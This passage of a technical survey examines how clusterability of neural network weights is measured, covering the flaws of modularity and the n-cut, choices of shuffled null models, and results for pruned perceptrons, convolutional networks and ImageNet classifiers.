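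The chance term causes this, because merging two clusters $X$ and $Y$ raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds the weight expected by chance, $\text{vol}(X)\,\text{vol}(Y)/2m$. In a large graph this expected weight can be less than a single edge, so one edge is enough for a merger to raise Q. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) estimates that two groups of equal volume are at risk of being merged when that volume is about $\sqrt{2m}$ or less.

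In the pruned perceptron with about 40,000 connections, $\sqrt{2m}$ is about 283 if every connection counts as 1. That is the combined degree of six or seven average neurons, and groups that small would merge if a single connection joined them. Larger groups can also merge if more connections join them. For example, two groups of about 45 neurons, each with a volume of 2,000, merge once more than 50 connections run between them, or only 2.5% of each group's connection ends. A small subnetwork with a clear function could therefore easily be merged into a larger cluster.

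One remedy is to multiply the chance term by an adjustable number, with higher values yielding smaller clusters. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones, and that when group sizes vary enough, no value avoids both errors. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* cites a proof that a different criterion, the Constant Potts Model, is free of the resolution limit under one formal definition, but argues that this definition doesn't fully address the original problem.

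Q can also be high in a network with no real clusters. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that random graphs have substantial modularity from chance fluctuations alone. Q's null model gives the weight expected within clusters chosen before seeing the edges, but an algorithm chooses clusters after seeing them, from an enormous number of candidates, and some will fit chance patterns in any particular graph. A Q of 0.3 therefore means little without a baseline from running the same search on random networks.

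Even when the score is well above chance, which nodes belong to which cluster may be arbitrary. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) found in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that a network typically has an exponential number of distinct partitions with high Q, none of them clearly the best. In three metabolic networks, partitions with nearly equal Q differed in the sizes of the modules and in which nodes belonged to the largest ones. This is a bigger problem for lesion experiments than for comparisons of scores. Two runs of an algorithm could give almost the same Q but assign a neuron to different clusters, so switching off the neuron's cluster would remove a different set of neurons in each case.

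### When a pattern is too faint to find

There is also a point below which real groups leave too little trace in the graph for an algorithm to recover them. Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, calculated this threshold for random graphs with two communities of equal size. Suppose that each node has on average $k_{\text{in}}$ edges to its own community and $k_{\text{out}}$ to the other, for a total of $K$. One might expect any surplus of $k_{\text{in}}$ to give the communities away eventually. But if all edges weigh the same, an algorithm does better than guessing only when

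$$k_{\text{in}} - k_{\text{out}} > \sqrt{K}.$$

Random weights unrelated to the communities make the communities harder to find. The threshold becomes $\sqrt{K \langle w^2\rangle}/\langle w\rangle$, where $\langle w\rangle$ is the average weight and $\langle w^2\rangle$ the average squared weight. Exponentially distributed weights, many small and a few large, raise it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For $K = 128$, the surplus then has to exceed 16 edges per node, up from about 11. If the weights are absolute values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, the threshold rises by about 25%. In such cases, ignoring the weights would make the communities easier to find.

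In a dense perceptron, by contrast, every possible edge between adjacent layers is present, so only the weights can distinguish one group from another. Radicchi and colleagues analyzed a similar case where nodes connect without regard to community but edges inside communities are heavier on average. With $K = 128$ and exponential weights, edges inside communities have to be about 28% heavier than those between communities. If the weights are constant within each kind of edge, 19% is enough.

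These figures are only a rough guide to neural networks, because the model allows any two nodes to connect, whereas a neural network's layers restrict which neurons can connect. Still, an algorithm's failure to find clusters doesn't prove that a network has no groups. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that taking logarithms of the weights, or replacing them with ranks, might help by reducing the influence of very large weights, but they leave this to future work.

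### Clusters produced by depth

The order of the layers is enough to create clusters. Suppose a network has six layers joined by five weight matrices, each with the same total weight $w$, and all neurons in a layer have the same connections. Cutting the network between the third and fourth layers severs one matrix and leaves two intact on each side. Each half has a volume of $2 \times 2w + w = 5w$, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Four fifths of the weight stays inside the halves, compared with the one half expected by chance, so Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Both scores are better than those of the six-neuron network, which had a real division in its weights.

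The effect grows with depth. Fifty such layers, divided into five consecutive blocks of ten, have a Q of about 0.72.

Depth probably explains the two-cluster results of Filan and colleagues. Their perceptron also has six layers, but its first weight matrix is about three times as large as each matrix between hidden layers. If all the matrices had the same average absolute weight after pruning, cutting between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34. The trained networks averaged 0.333, and copies with their weights shuffled within each layer averaged 0.330. Shuffling does not change the total weight of each matrix, so a cut that follows depth should score about the same before and after. The match with the predicted 0.34 is only suggestive, because trained layers differ in their average weights. With 12 clusters and six layers, a partition by whole layers is impossible,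 but depth may still influence which neurons are grouped together.

A cluster made of whole layers may be meaningful, since early and late layers often have different functions. But it would appear in any layered network, trained or untrained, so it can't show that training has divided the network into parts.

Q rewards division by depth because its null model includes edges that a layered network cannot have. *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks* (2012) notes that this null model is most useful where any pair of nodes could in principle connect. In the six-layer example, 68% of the null model's weight falls on pairs of neurons that are not in adjacent layers and so cannot share an edge. Any partition that groups adjacent layers and separates distant ones therefore easily scores above the baseline. Lange and colleagues avoid this problem by applying Q to similarities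 between neurons in a single layer, where every pair can have a nonzero value.

A null model that accounts for the layers would spread the weight of each matrix only over the pairs of neurons that matrix connects. The expected weight between two neurons in adjacent layers would be the first neuron's total outgoing weight times the second's total incoming weight, divided by the total weight of the matrix. Under this baseline, the cut between the third and fourth layers scores 0, and the split by number in the six-neuron network still scores 0.25.

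The standard null model can also break up modules that run through the whole network. Soligo and colleagues found that few of Louvain's clusters spanned the full depth of their networks, although diagrams clearly showed modules that did. A module that extends through several layers has no edges between its distant layers, where the null model places some, so splitting it can raise Q. The input layer caused a further problem because an input that feeds many neurons creates a dense patch of edges in one weight matrix, which Louvain tends to turn into a separate cluster.

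As a remedy, Soligo and colleagues leave the input neurons out of the initial clustering and later attach each one to the cluster with which it has the strongest connections. They also merge adjacent clusters as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the average share of the edge weight touching a cluster that lies inside that cluster. The second measures how well the partition agrees with another partition, computed from correlations between the neurons' activations. Across their networks, merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7%.

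Some of that improvement is automatic because the procedure chooses mergers that increase these scores. Using activations to select the clusters also means that agreement between the wiring and the activity is no longer independent evidence that structural clusters have distinct functions. That evidence has to come from another test, such as lesioning.

### Tiny, nearly disconnected clusters

The n-cut also has a weakness with very small clusters. Dividing by volume penalizes cutting off a lone neuron, as it did for Shi and Malik's lone pixels, but a pair of neurons can avoid the penalty. If two neurons share an edge of weight 1 and have edges totaling only 0.02 to the rest of the network, their volume is 2.02 and they add just 0.01 to the n-cut. A partition into eleven such pairs and one cluster with everything else has an n-cut of about 0.11. Typical scores for 12 clusters are between 8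 and 10, so the network would appear extremely clusterable even though nearly all of it is in one cluster.

Spectral clustering tends to find these partitions because it uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and each nearly disconnected piece produces an eigenvalue close to zero. Filan and colleagues found n-cuts close to zero in some networks trained with L2 regularization. They attributed these to small groups that were effectively cut off from the rest, and retrained the networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This kept misleading scores out of the averages, but it also selected L2 networks partly by the quantity being measured. If the volume of every cluster were reported, readers could spot the problem and no networks would have to be discarded.

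This failure hardly affects Q. In a network with a total edge weight of 10,000, splitting off one of these pairs raises Q by about 0.0002. However, maximizing Q can merge small, real groups into larger ones, whereas small groups that don't matter can dominate the n-cut.

### Grouping neurons with similar connections

The method that Watanabe and colleagues use to group the neurons of a layer by their connections begins by discarding the exact weights. A connection counts as present if its absolute weight is at least some threshold $\xi$, and as absent otherwise. Each community $c$ in a layer has two lists of probabilities. The entry $\tau_{c,i}$ is the probability that an incoming connection of the community comes from neuron $i$ in the previous layer, and $\tau'_{c,j}$ is the probability that an outgoing one goes to neuron $j$ in the next. If $\pi_c$ is the overall share of neurons in community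 $c$, the probability that neuron $n$ belongs to it is

$$q_{n,c} = \frac{\pi_c \prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{A_{in}} \prod_j {\tau'}_{c,j}^{B_{nj}}}{\sum_s \pi_s \prod_i \tau_{s,i}^{A_{in}} \prod_j {\tau'}_{s,j}^{B_{nj}}},$$

where $A_{in}$ and $B_{nj}$ are 1 for connections that are present and 0 for the rest. Neither the memberships nor the connection probabilities are known at the start. An algorithm called expectation–maximization estimates each from the other in turn, for 200 rounds. Watanabe and colleagues ran it ten times per layer from random starting values and kept the result with the highest expected likelihood.

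In the six-neuron network, the n-cut puts $a_1$ and $b_1$ together because a heavy edge joins them. Watanabe and colleagues' method would never do so, because the two neurons are in different layers. In a larger network, it would group middle-layer neurons that receive connections from the same inputs and send connections to the same outputs. Depth cannot create false communities with this method, because no community extends beyond one layer. In the six-layer chain without internal structure, all the neurons in a layer have the same connections, so nothing distinguishes them.

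However, the method doesn't directly produce a module that runs from input to output. Watanabe and colleagues build one afterwards by drawing "bundled connections" between communities in adjacent layers, for instance wherever the fraction of possible connections present exceeds a second threshold. Several such rules are possible, and each can give a different picture of the same network. Combining incoming and outgoing connections in one criterion is also a choice, since Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by their responses often gives different results from grouping them by their effects.

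Watanabe and colleagues tested how well the method works as connections are added between separate networks. They generated data from three small networks with one to ten random bundles of connections added between them, and trained a new network on the combined data. The method recovered the three groups almost correctly with up to seven bundles. With eight or more, communities in the same layer shared so many connections that the method could no longer separate them.

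They hold that Q does not apply directly to a layered network, so they scored their partitions on a different graph, where the weight between two neurons is the number of other neurons to which both connect. A high Q then means that neurons in the same community share many neighbors. For networks trained on three unrelated problems, a higher Q usually went with a lower error on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.61. The relationship was weaker when the inputs depended strongly on one another. In networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was practically zero, at −0.028.

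## Choosing the random networks to compare with

A raw n-cut means little on its own, because uneven weights create some clusters even when they are placed at random. When every weight in the six-neuron network is 2, its n-cut is 1. If each pair of adjacent layers instead has two weights of 3 and two of 1 in random positions, the best two-way split has an n-cut of 0.72 on average, even though the total weight is the same and the weights were not arranged to form groups.

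A network's shape also affects its score. Before training, Filan and colleagues measured n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 for their perceptrons, and between 8.45 and 8.63 for a version of VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network. After training and pruning on handwritten digits, the perceptrons averaged 8.88, so an untrained VGG looks more clusterable than the trained perceptrons.

A score therefore needs a null model, and the choice of null model determines what the comparison tests. A null model randomizes some properties of a network and holds the rest fixed, and the comparison tests the randomized ones (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026, *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*).

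### Fresh initialization

The simplest comparison is with untrained networks of the same shape, whose weights are drawn from the random starting distribution. It tests whether the trained network is more clusterable than it would have been before training. Any change in the weights can affect the result, including changes unrelated to grouping.

Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks learned nothing, with an accuracy of 10% on ten classes. Their average n-cut fell from 10.29 before pruning to 9.34 after it. Copies of the pruned networks with the same weights in shuffled positions averaged 9.33, so the drop came from setting most weights to zero, regardless of which ones. Compared with fresh networks, though, the pruned ones look clearly more clusterable.

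### Shuffling the weights within each layer

The shuffled copies are the main null model in this literature, and the basis for relative clusterability. They test whether the positions of the weights matter, given their sizes. The procedure for a perceptron is as follows:

1. Randomly permute the entries of each weight matrix. Each pair of adjacent layers keeps the same set of weights, zeros included.
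2. Turn the shuffled network into a graph, cluster it into 12 groups and compute the n-cut.
3. Repeat until there are 50 shuffled copies, and compare their n-cuts with that of the trained network.

For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues shuffle the edge weights between channels, so each slice of a filter stays intact. Shuffling also helps control for clusters produced by depth.

If $r$ of the $n$ shuffled copies have an n-cut as low as the trained network's or lower, the one-sided p-value is

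$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the trained network itself as one possible arrangement of its weights. With 50 shuffles, if training had placed the weights at random, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the 51 networks. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/51, or just under 0.02. With 100 shuffles the minimum is about 0.01, and with the 10,000 resamples that *Transformer Connectomics* used for attention heads it is 0.0001. Training several networks also lowers the minimum. The probability that five independently trained networks would each beat all 50 of their shuffles by chance is about three in a billion.

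The test is one-sided, so it detects only unusually low n-cuts. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports ten unpruned perceptrons, trained without dropout on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, that were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles, so their p-values were all 1. A table that counts only significant networks would list them as 0 out of 10, the same as networks in the middle of their shuffle distributions.

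The six-neuron network is small enough that we can list every shuffle. Each weight matrix has four positions for its two weights of 3, so each matrix has six arrangements and the network has 36. If the algorithm always finds the best two-way split, the n-cuts are as follows.

| Best n-cut | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 |
| 0.58 | 8 |
| 0.76 | 16 |
| 1.00 | 6 |

In four of the six best arrangements, the weights of 3 form two separate chains from the first layer to the last. The best split separates these chains, as in the original network, though some neurons may have swapped partners. In the other two arrangements, both 3s in the first matrix lead to one middle neuron, and both 3s in the second matrix start from the other. The best split then follows depth, grouping $a_1$ and $a_2$ with the first of these middle neurons, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the second.

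The original network has the lowest n-cut that its weights allow, but six of the 36 arrangements share that n-cut, so its exact p-value is 1/6. More shuffles would only estimate that figure more precisely. Real layers have far too many arrangements for this to be a problem.

### Significant differences can be small

Filan and colleagues also report a Z-score. They subtract the mean n-cut of the shuffled networks from the trained network's n-cut, then divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled networks' n-cuts. For the six-neuron network, the mean is 0.718 and the standard deviation is 0.162, so the Z-score is (0.5 − 0.718)/0.162, or about −1.35. The number of shuffles sets a minimum for the p-value but not for the Z-score.

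However, a network can have a large Z-score even if its clusters are poorly separated. ResNet-34, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, had an n-cut of 6.318, while 100 shuffled versions of it averaged 6.375 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Its n-cut was therefore more than 50 standard deviations below the mean, although the exact figure is unreliable because such a small standard deviation has been rounded. In absolute terms, the n-cut was less than 1% lower. In the trained network, 52.7% of the edge weight left a typical cluster, compared with 53.1% in the shuffled networks, a difference too small to help much if someone hopes to study the clusters one at a time.

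ResNet-18, a smaller relative, had an n-cut of 7.90 against an average of 8.51 for its shuffles, a reduction of about 7%. Its Z-score was only about −2.2, because the n-cuts of its shuffles varied much more. Both networks had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. The Z-score and p-value don't show which network's clusters are more separate, so the n-cuts need to be reported too.

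Converting Z-scores into probabilities by assuming a normal distribution is also unsafe, because *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* found that some shuffle distributions had two peaks or long tails. The paper offered no explanation for either.

### Keeping the zeros in place

A pruned network may be more clusterable than its shuffled versions either because pruning left connections in a clusterable pattern or because the larger remaining weights are concentrated inside groups. Shuffling only the non-zero weights distinguishes these explanations because it preserves the pattern of connections. *Complex Networks and Symmetry I* (2010) describes the same null model for weighted networks in general, as a way to test whether the weights add information beyond the pattern of links.

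Filan and colleagues plotted results for some representative pruned networks, all of which were more clusterable than these topology-preserving shuffles. Clusterability therefore depends on the weight values as well as the pattern of zeros, at least in those networks. The run-by-run results in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four clusters and 320 shuffles, are more mixed. On MNIST (handwritten digits), 7 of 10 pruned networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every topology-preserving shuffle, as were 9 of 10 trained with dropout. On Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the counts were 0 without dropout and 7 with it, and on CIFAR-10 they were 0 and 2.

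The averages are easier to interpret with an identity from Bertamini and colleagues. Let $s$ be the trained network's score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation for networks with both connections and weights randomized, and $\bar{s}$ the average score when the connections stay in place but the weights move. Then

$$\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\bar{s} - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma}.$$

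The first term on the right is the contribution of the connection pattern, and the second is that of the weights' positions within that pattern. Without the division by $\sigma$, the same split applies directly to the n-cut. The table shows this split for the averages of the ten pruned networks in each group.

| Training | Trained | Zeros kept | All shuffled | Due to pattern of zeros | Due to weight positions |
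|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 | +0.026 | −0.068 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.841 | 1.905 | 2.037 | −0.132 | −0.064 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 | −0.050 | −0.063 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.727 | 1.794 | 2.015 | −0.221 | −0.067 |

The positions of the weights lowered the n-cut by about 0.065 in all four groups, or 1.6 percentage points of a typical cluster's edge weight. Nearly all the extra clusterability with dropout came from which weights were zero. Without dropout, the MNIST networks' connection patterns were slightly less clusterable than random ones, but the weight values more than offset this. The CIFAR-10 networks varied too much for their averages to be informative.

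With 320 shuffles, $r$ could be any whole number from 0 to 320, but every p-value in the tables behind the run-by-run counts corresponds to an $r$ that is a multiple of ten. The most likely explanation is that there were only 32 different shuffles and each was counted ten times. If so, the smallest possible p-value was 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of 0.003. Nine networks out of ten would still be very unlikely to beat all 32 shuffles by chance, but each individual result would be weaker evidence than its reported p-value suggests.

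Topology-preserving shuffles can also miss real separation. Suppose pruning removes the four weights of 1 from the six-neuron network, leaving two disconnected chains with an n-cut of 0. All the remaining weights are 3, so shuffling them changes nothing and the p-value is 1. The separation lies entirely in the pattern of zeros, which these shuffles hold fixed. Shuffling the zeros as well gives a p-value of 14/36, because 14 of the 36 possible arrangements fall into separate pieces.

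### Keeping each neuron's connections

Both kinds of shuffle change each neuron's total weight, a side effect that *Prominence and control* (2008) points out for reshuffling weights across a whole network. A trained network may rely heavily on some neurons and hardly use others, and shuffling evens out these differences. The network can therefore differ from its shuffled versions even if its neurons don't form separate groups.

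Degree-preserving rewiring randomizes a network while keeping the number of connections at each neuron the same. It repeatedly picks two connections, say from $a$ to $b$ and from $c$ to $d$, and replaces them with connections from $a$ to $d$ and from $c$ to $b$, unless one of these already exists. Comparing the original network with the rewired ones tests whether its connections form groups beyond what the neurons' connection counts would produce. In a layered network, both connections have to come from the same weight matrix, or the swap could create a link that skips a layer. In a dense perceptron, no swap is possible because every permitted connection already exists.

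A stricter null model of this kind can overturn a result. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared a network wired like a fruit fly's visual system with random networks of equal size. The fly network at first seemed to learn faster and with less activity. Its lower early error disappeared when both networks started from fresh weights instead of weights already trained on the fly wiring, and its lower activity disappeared when the random networks also matched its degrees. The second comparison is less decisive because Dhiman made only 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, which left at least two thirds of the fly's connections in place.

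Rewiring a weighted network also requires a rule for placing the weights on the new connections, so the comparison mixes the effects of wiring and weight placement. Bertamini and colleagues measured both effects in 200 human brain networks, which they used as fixed recurrent networks for a prediction task. The brain networks outperformed degree-preserving rewirings by an average of 0.98 standard deviations, but 28% of that advantage came from the placement of the weights. The researchers found that a single random placement can shift the result by about one standard deviation, so they averaged over at least 25 placements.

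Random networks can also approximately preserve each neuron's total weight. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) introduced a null model that keeps the degrees and the set of weights. In networks of at least 100 nodes, the nodes' total weights correlated with the originals at above 0.9.

In the original six-neuron network, with its weights of 3 and 1, only six of the 36 arrangements preserve every neuron's total weight, and these are the same six that score 0.5. The p-value against this null model is therefore 1, compared with 1/6 for ordinary shuffling. The slight evidence for unusual grouping under ordinary shuffling came from arrangements that changed the neurons' totals.

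### The L1 anomaly

The strangest comparison in Filan and colleagues involves perceptrons trained on MNIST with L1 regularization and then pruned. Their n-cuts averaged 10.06, about 22 standard deviations *above* the average of 2.72 for their shuffled copies (standard deviation 0.33). With the same training on Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 9.94 for the trained networks and 4.59 for the shuffled copies.

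The shuffled copies are the unusual part. An n-cut of 10.06 is close to that of an untrained perceptron, but shuffles of networks pruned without L1 regularization averaged 9.18. We need to explain why L1-trained weights become so easy to cut when their positions are random.

Filan and colleagues describe the effects of L1 and L2 regularization as irregular. Two of their other observations suggest a mechanism, though applying them to this case is an inference. Some L2-trained networks have near-zero n-cuts because they contain nearly disconnected groups of neurons, and having more weights near zero makes a network easier to cut. L1 regularization leaves only a few large weights, and shuffling scatters them across the layer, where many of them may join two neurons whose other weights are all tiny.

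A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose each matrix in a stack of 256-neuron layers has 100 large weights in random positions. About 21 of them will share no neuron with another large weight, so each of these joins two neurons into a nearly disconnected pair. Eleven such pairs are enough to bring a 12-cluster n-cut close to zero. The shuffled networks' actual average is 2.72, so their separation must be less complete than in this example.

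Training would tend to remove isolated pairs. A large weight into a neuron is useless if the neuron's outgoing weights are all close to zero, but the L1 penalty still applies to it, so training shrinks it. The large weights that survive should therefore form paths from the pixels to the outputs. If many of these paths share neurons, the network will be hard to divide.

L1 regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for the anomaly. Unpruned VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization had an average n-cut of 8.19, against 3.82 for their shuffles. Filan and colleagues also trained perceptrons to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers. With L1 regularization and pruning, these networks averaged 6.67, against 8.47 for their shuffles. Computing 512 outputs may have required too many substantial weights for the shuffled networks to break into pieces, but the n-cuts alone aren't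 enough to confirm this.

If this explanation is right, listing the size and volume of each cluster in the shuffled networks should reveal many tiny clusters. A second test could use shuffles that preserve each neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight. Large weights would then stay on neurons that have other large weights, and the average n-cut of the shuffles should rise from 2.72 to much nearer 10 if the explanation is right.

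## What clustering the weights shows in dense and pruned image networks

The first measurements used perceptrons small enough to train many times. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* trained ten networks per condition, each with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each network made 20 passes through the data, then 20 more while pruning raised the share of zero weights from 50% to 90%. The paper used pruning by analogy with living things, where pressure to minimize connections plausibly causes modularity. With four clusters and 320 shuffles per network, all ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and seven of the ten trained on MNIST had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

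CIFAR-10, shrunk to 28 by 28 gray pixels, gave nearly the opposite result. Only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of them. With dropout, the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles rose to ten, ten and nine out of ten on the three datasets. This was surprising because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others, which might be expected to spread its weight widely. The paper offers no explanation. One possibility is that dropout favors redundant groups of neurons, which could be wired separately while doing the same job.

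In 2021, Filan and colleagues repeated the perceptron experiments with 12 clusters, 50 shuffles and five networks per condition, and measured each network before and after pruning. The table gives the averages for networks trained without L1 or L2 regularization. Dividing an n-cut by 12 gives the share of edge weight that leaves a typical cluster. The last column is the difference between the two shares in percentage points.

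| Training | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 83.5% | 84.7% | 1.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83.1% | 85.8% | 2.8 |
| MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74.0% | 76.5% | 2.5 |
| MNIST, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% | 77.1% | 7.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.88 | 10.08 | 82.4% | 84.0% | 1.6 |
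| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 9.70 | 10.05 | 80.8% | 83.8% | 3.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.69 | 9.03 | 72.4% | 75.3% | 2.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned, dropout | 8.11 | 9.13 | 67.6% | 76.1% | 8.5 |

Each of the 40 networks behind these averages had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles. This result was unreliable with L2 regularization, where one network in ten met that standard before pruning and six in ten did after. No network with L1 regularization met it, for the same reasons that explain the L1 anomaly.

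From these results, Filan and colleagues concluded that image-classifying perceptrons reliably have lower n-cuts than 98% of their shuffles, as long as training uses neither L1 nor L2 regularization. This holds for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not for the CIFAR-10 perceptrons of 2020, which the 2021 paper left out. Even with ten clusters, only two of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. This may be partly because those ten networks classified only 42% of new images correctly.

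### Convolutional networks

The pattern largely disappeared in a small convolutional network with three hidden layers of 64 channels, although the network classified MNIST with about 99% accuracy. Without L1 or L2 regularization, three of 20 unpruned networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. After pruning, none of the 40 networks did, whatever the regularization. On MNIST without regularization, pruning made the networks more clusterable, lowering their average n-cut from 10.69 to 10.46, but it lowered the average for their shuffles from 10.67 to 10.03, so the pruned networks were less clusterable than their shuffles on average.

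The exception was L2 regularization without pruning. On MNIST these networks had an average n-cut of 8.05, against 10.25 for their shuffles. This difference of 18 percentage points is the largest for any networks in the paper not specially trained or initialized to be clusterable. It may well be spurious, because L2 regularization sometimes left small, nearly disconnected groups in the perceptrons, and two or three such groups among the 12 clusters would be enough to lower the n-cut by this much. Pruning reversed the difference, to 10.75 against 9.76, which fits this explanation because pruning would delete groups held together only by small weights. The cluster sizes would show whether such groups caused the difference.

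The larger test used a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 in color, with 86–91% accuracy. Before pruning, one of 25 networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. After pruning, none of the 15 networks trained without dropout met this criterion, but all five with dropout alone did, as did four of the five with both dropout and L2 regularization. The average n-cut was 6.34 with dropout alone, against 7.98 for the shuffles, and 6.14 with both, against 7.99. These differences of 14 and 15 percentage points are about twice as large as in the best perceptrons. Filan and colleagues point out that dropout is standard practice for such networks but pruning is not, so the result doesn't describe the networks that people ordinarily train.

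Filan and colleagues tested six published ImageNet classifiers, which are closer to ordinary practice. They downloaded one trained copy of each and compared its n-cut with those of 100 shuffled versions. Five classifiers had lower n-cuts than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99 of its own.

| Network | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Difference |
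|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% | 5.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 52.7% | 53.1% | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% | 0.3 |

Inception-V3 clusters well in absolute terms, with three quarters of a typical cluster's edge weight staying inside it, but its shuffled copies cluster almost as well. Filan and colleagues attribute the strong clustering to the network's modular architecture, in which parallel branches process the same input separately. The results from the shuffled copies support this explanation, because shuffling moves weights around without adding connections between branches.

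Depth probably accounts for much of the trend among the ResNets. If a plain chain of 48 layers joined by equally heavy weight matrices were cut into 12 blocks of four layers each, only 23% of a typical block's edge weight would leave the block, even if the weights had no other pattern. A network with 16 or 18 layers is too shallow for 12 such blocks.

The unpruned VGG-16 trained on ImageNet was more clusterable than its shuffles, which is odd because nearly all the unpruned VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 were not. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks differ in dataset, training recipe and some design details, and no experiment in the paper separates the effects of these differences. The paper also tested only one copy of each ImageNet model, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

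### Reliable differences, small differences

The pruned MNIST perceptrons with dropout lie about 23 standard deviations below their shuffles, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. But the clusters aren't very separate, since about 70% of a typical cluster's edge weight goes to other clusters, compared with 77% in the shuffles.

If clusters of equal volume had no relation to the weights, 92% of the edge weight would leave its cluster. The trained networks are 22 percentage points better than this baseline, and shuffled versions of them are 15 points better. Two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from having many zeros and uneven weights arranged in layers, and the other third comes from where training put the weights. In the unpruned MNIST networks without dropout, the improvement is much smaller, and the shuffled versions account for about 85% of it.

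These differences may be small, but they support Filan and colleagues' claim that many networks are more clusterable than their initialization or distribution of weights would lead one to expect, with the exceptions already described. They don't show that networks are modular enough for an analyst to study the parts separately. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Anyone studying one cluster of the best perceptron would have to account for outside connections with more than twice the weight of the inside ones.

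The 70% could overstate or understate how much the clusters interact, because a connection's weight doesn't measure its influence. For example, a heavy connection from a neuron that is rarely active has little effect. The figure is also an average, so a few clusters may be much more separate than the rest. The best reply to the objection is that clusters need not be isolated to be useful. If weak differences in wiring point to groups of neurons with distinct functions, clustering could still help researchers decide where to look. So the method's value depends on what the clusters do, which the n-cut does not measure.

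### Learning, memorizing and parallel tasks

Filan and colleagues also tried to find out why training makes perceptrons clusterable. They first considered whether the training procedure produces clusters even when the network learns nothing. The perceptrons trained on random pixels and random labels rule this out, since they learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Both results held after 1,000 passes of training instead of 20.

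They then made the random labels learnable by cutting the dataset to 3,000 images and keeping the images in a fixed order. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and after pruning each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Their n-cuts averaged 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles. Dropout interfered with memorizing, and the ten networks trained with it classified only 21% of the training images correctly on average. Six of them had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. Clusterability therefore seems to go with fitting the training data well.

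A task with random labels has no natural parts, yet the networks that memorized such labels differed from their shuffles by 3.4 percentage points, slightly more than the pruned digit classifiers trained without dropout. A difference of this size is therefore not evidence that a network has found meaningful sub-tasks. Different neurons might have memorized different images, but that division of labor would not help a person understand the network.

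Other experiments asked whether tasks that invite parallel work produce more clusterable networks. Filan and colleagues squeezed two images side by side into one frame. In the "same" version both images belong to one class, which is also the correct answer. In the "different" version the classes are independent, and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 beside a 5 counts as a 2. A network could devote some neurons to the left image and others to the right, and combine their results near the end. They expected the second version to yield more clusterable networks. These are the averages after pruning:

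| Images | Version | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Difference in share leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 2.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 3.4 |

The prediction held on MNIST, where the difference rose more than sixfold. On Fashion-MNIST the difference barely rose, and the raw n-cut moved opposite to the prediction. The two versions also differ in difficulty as well as in parallel structure. Pruned Fashion-MNIST networks had test accuracies of about 94% on "same" and 72% on "different".

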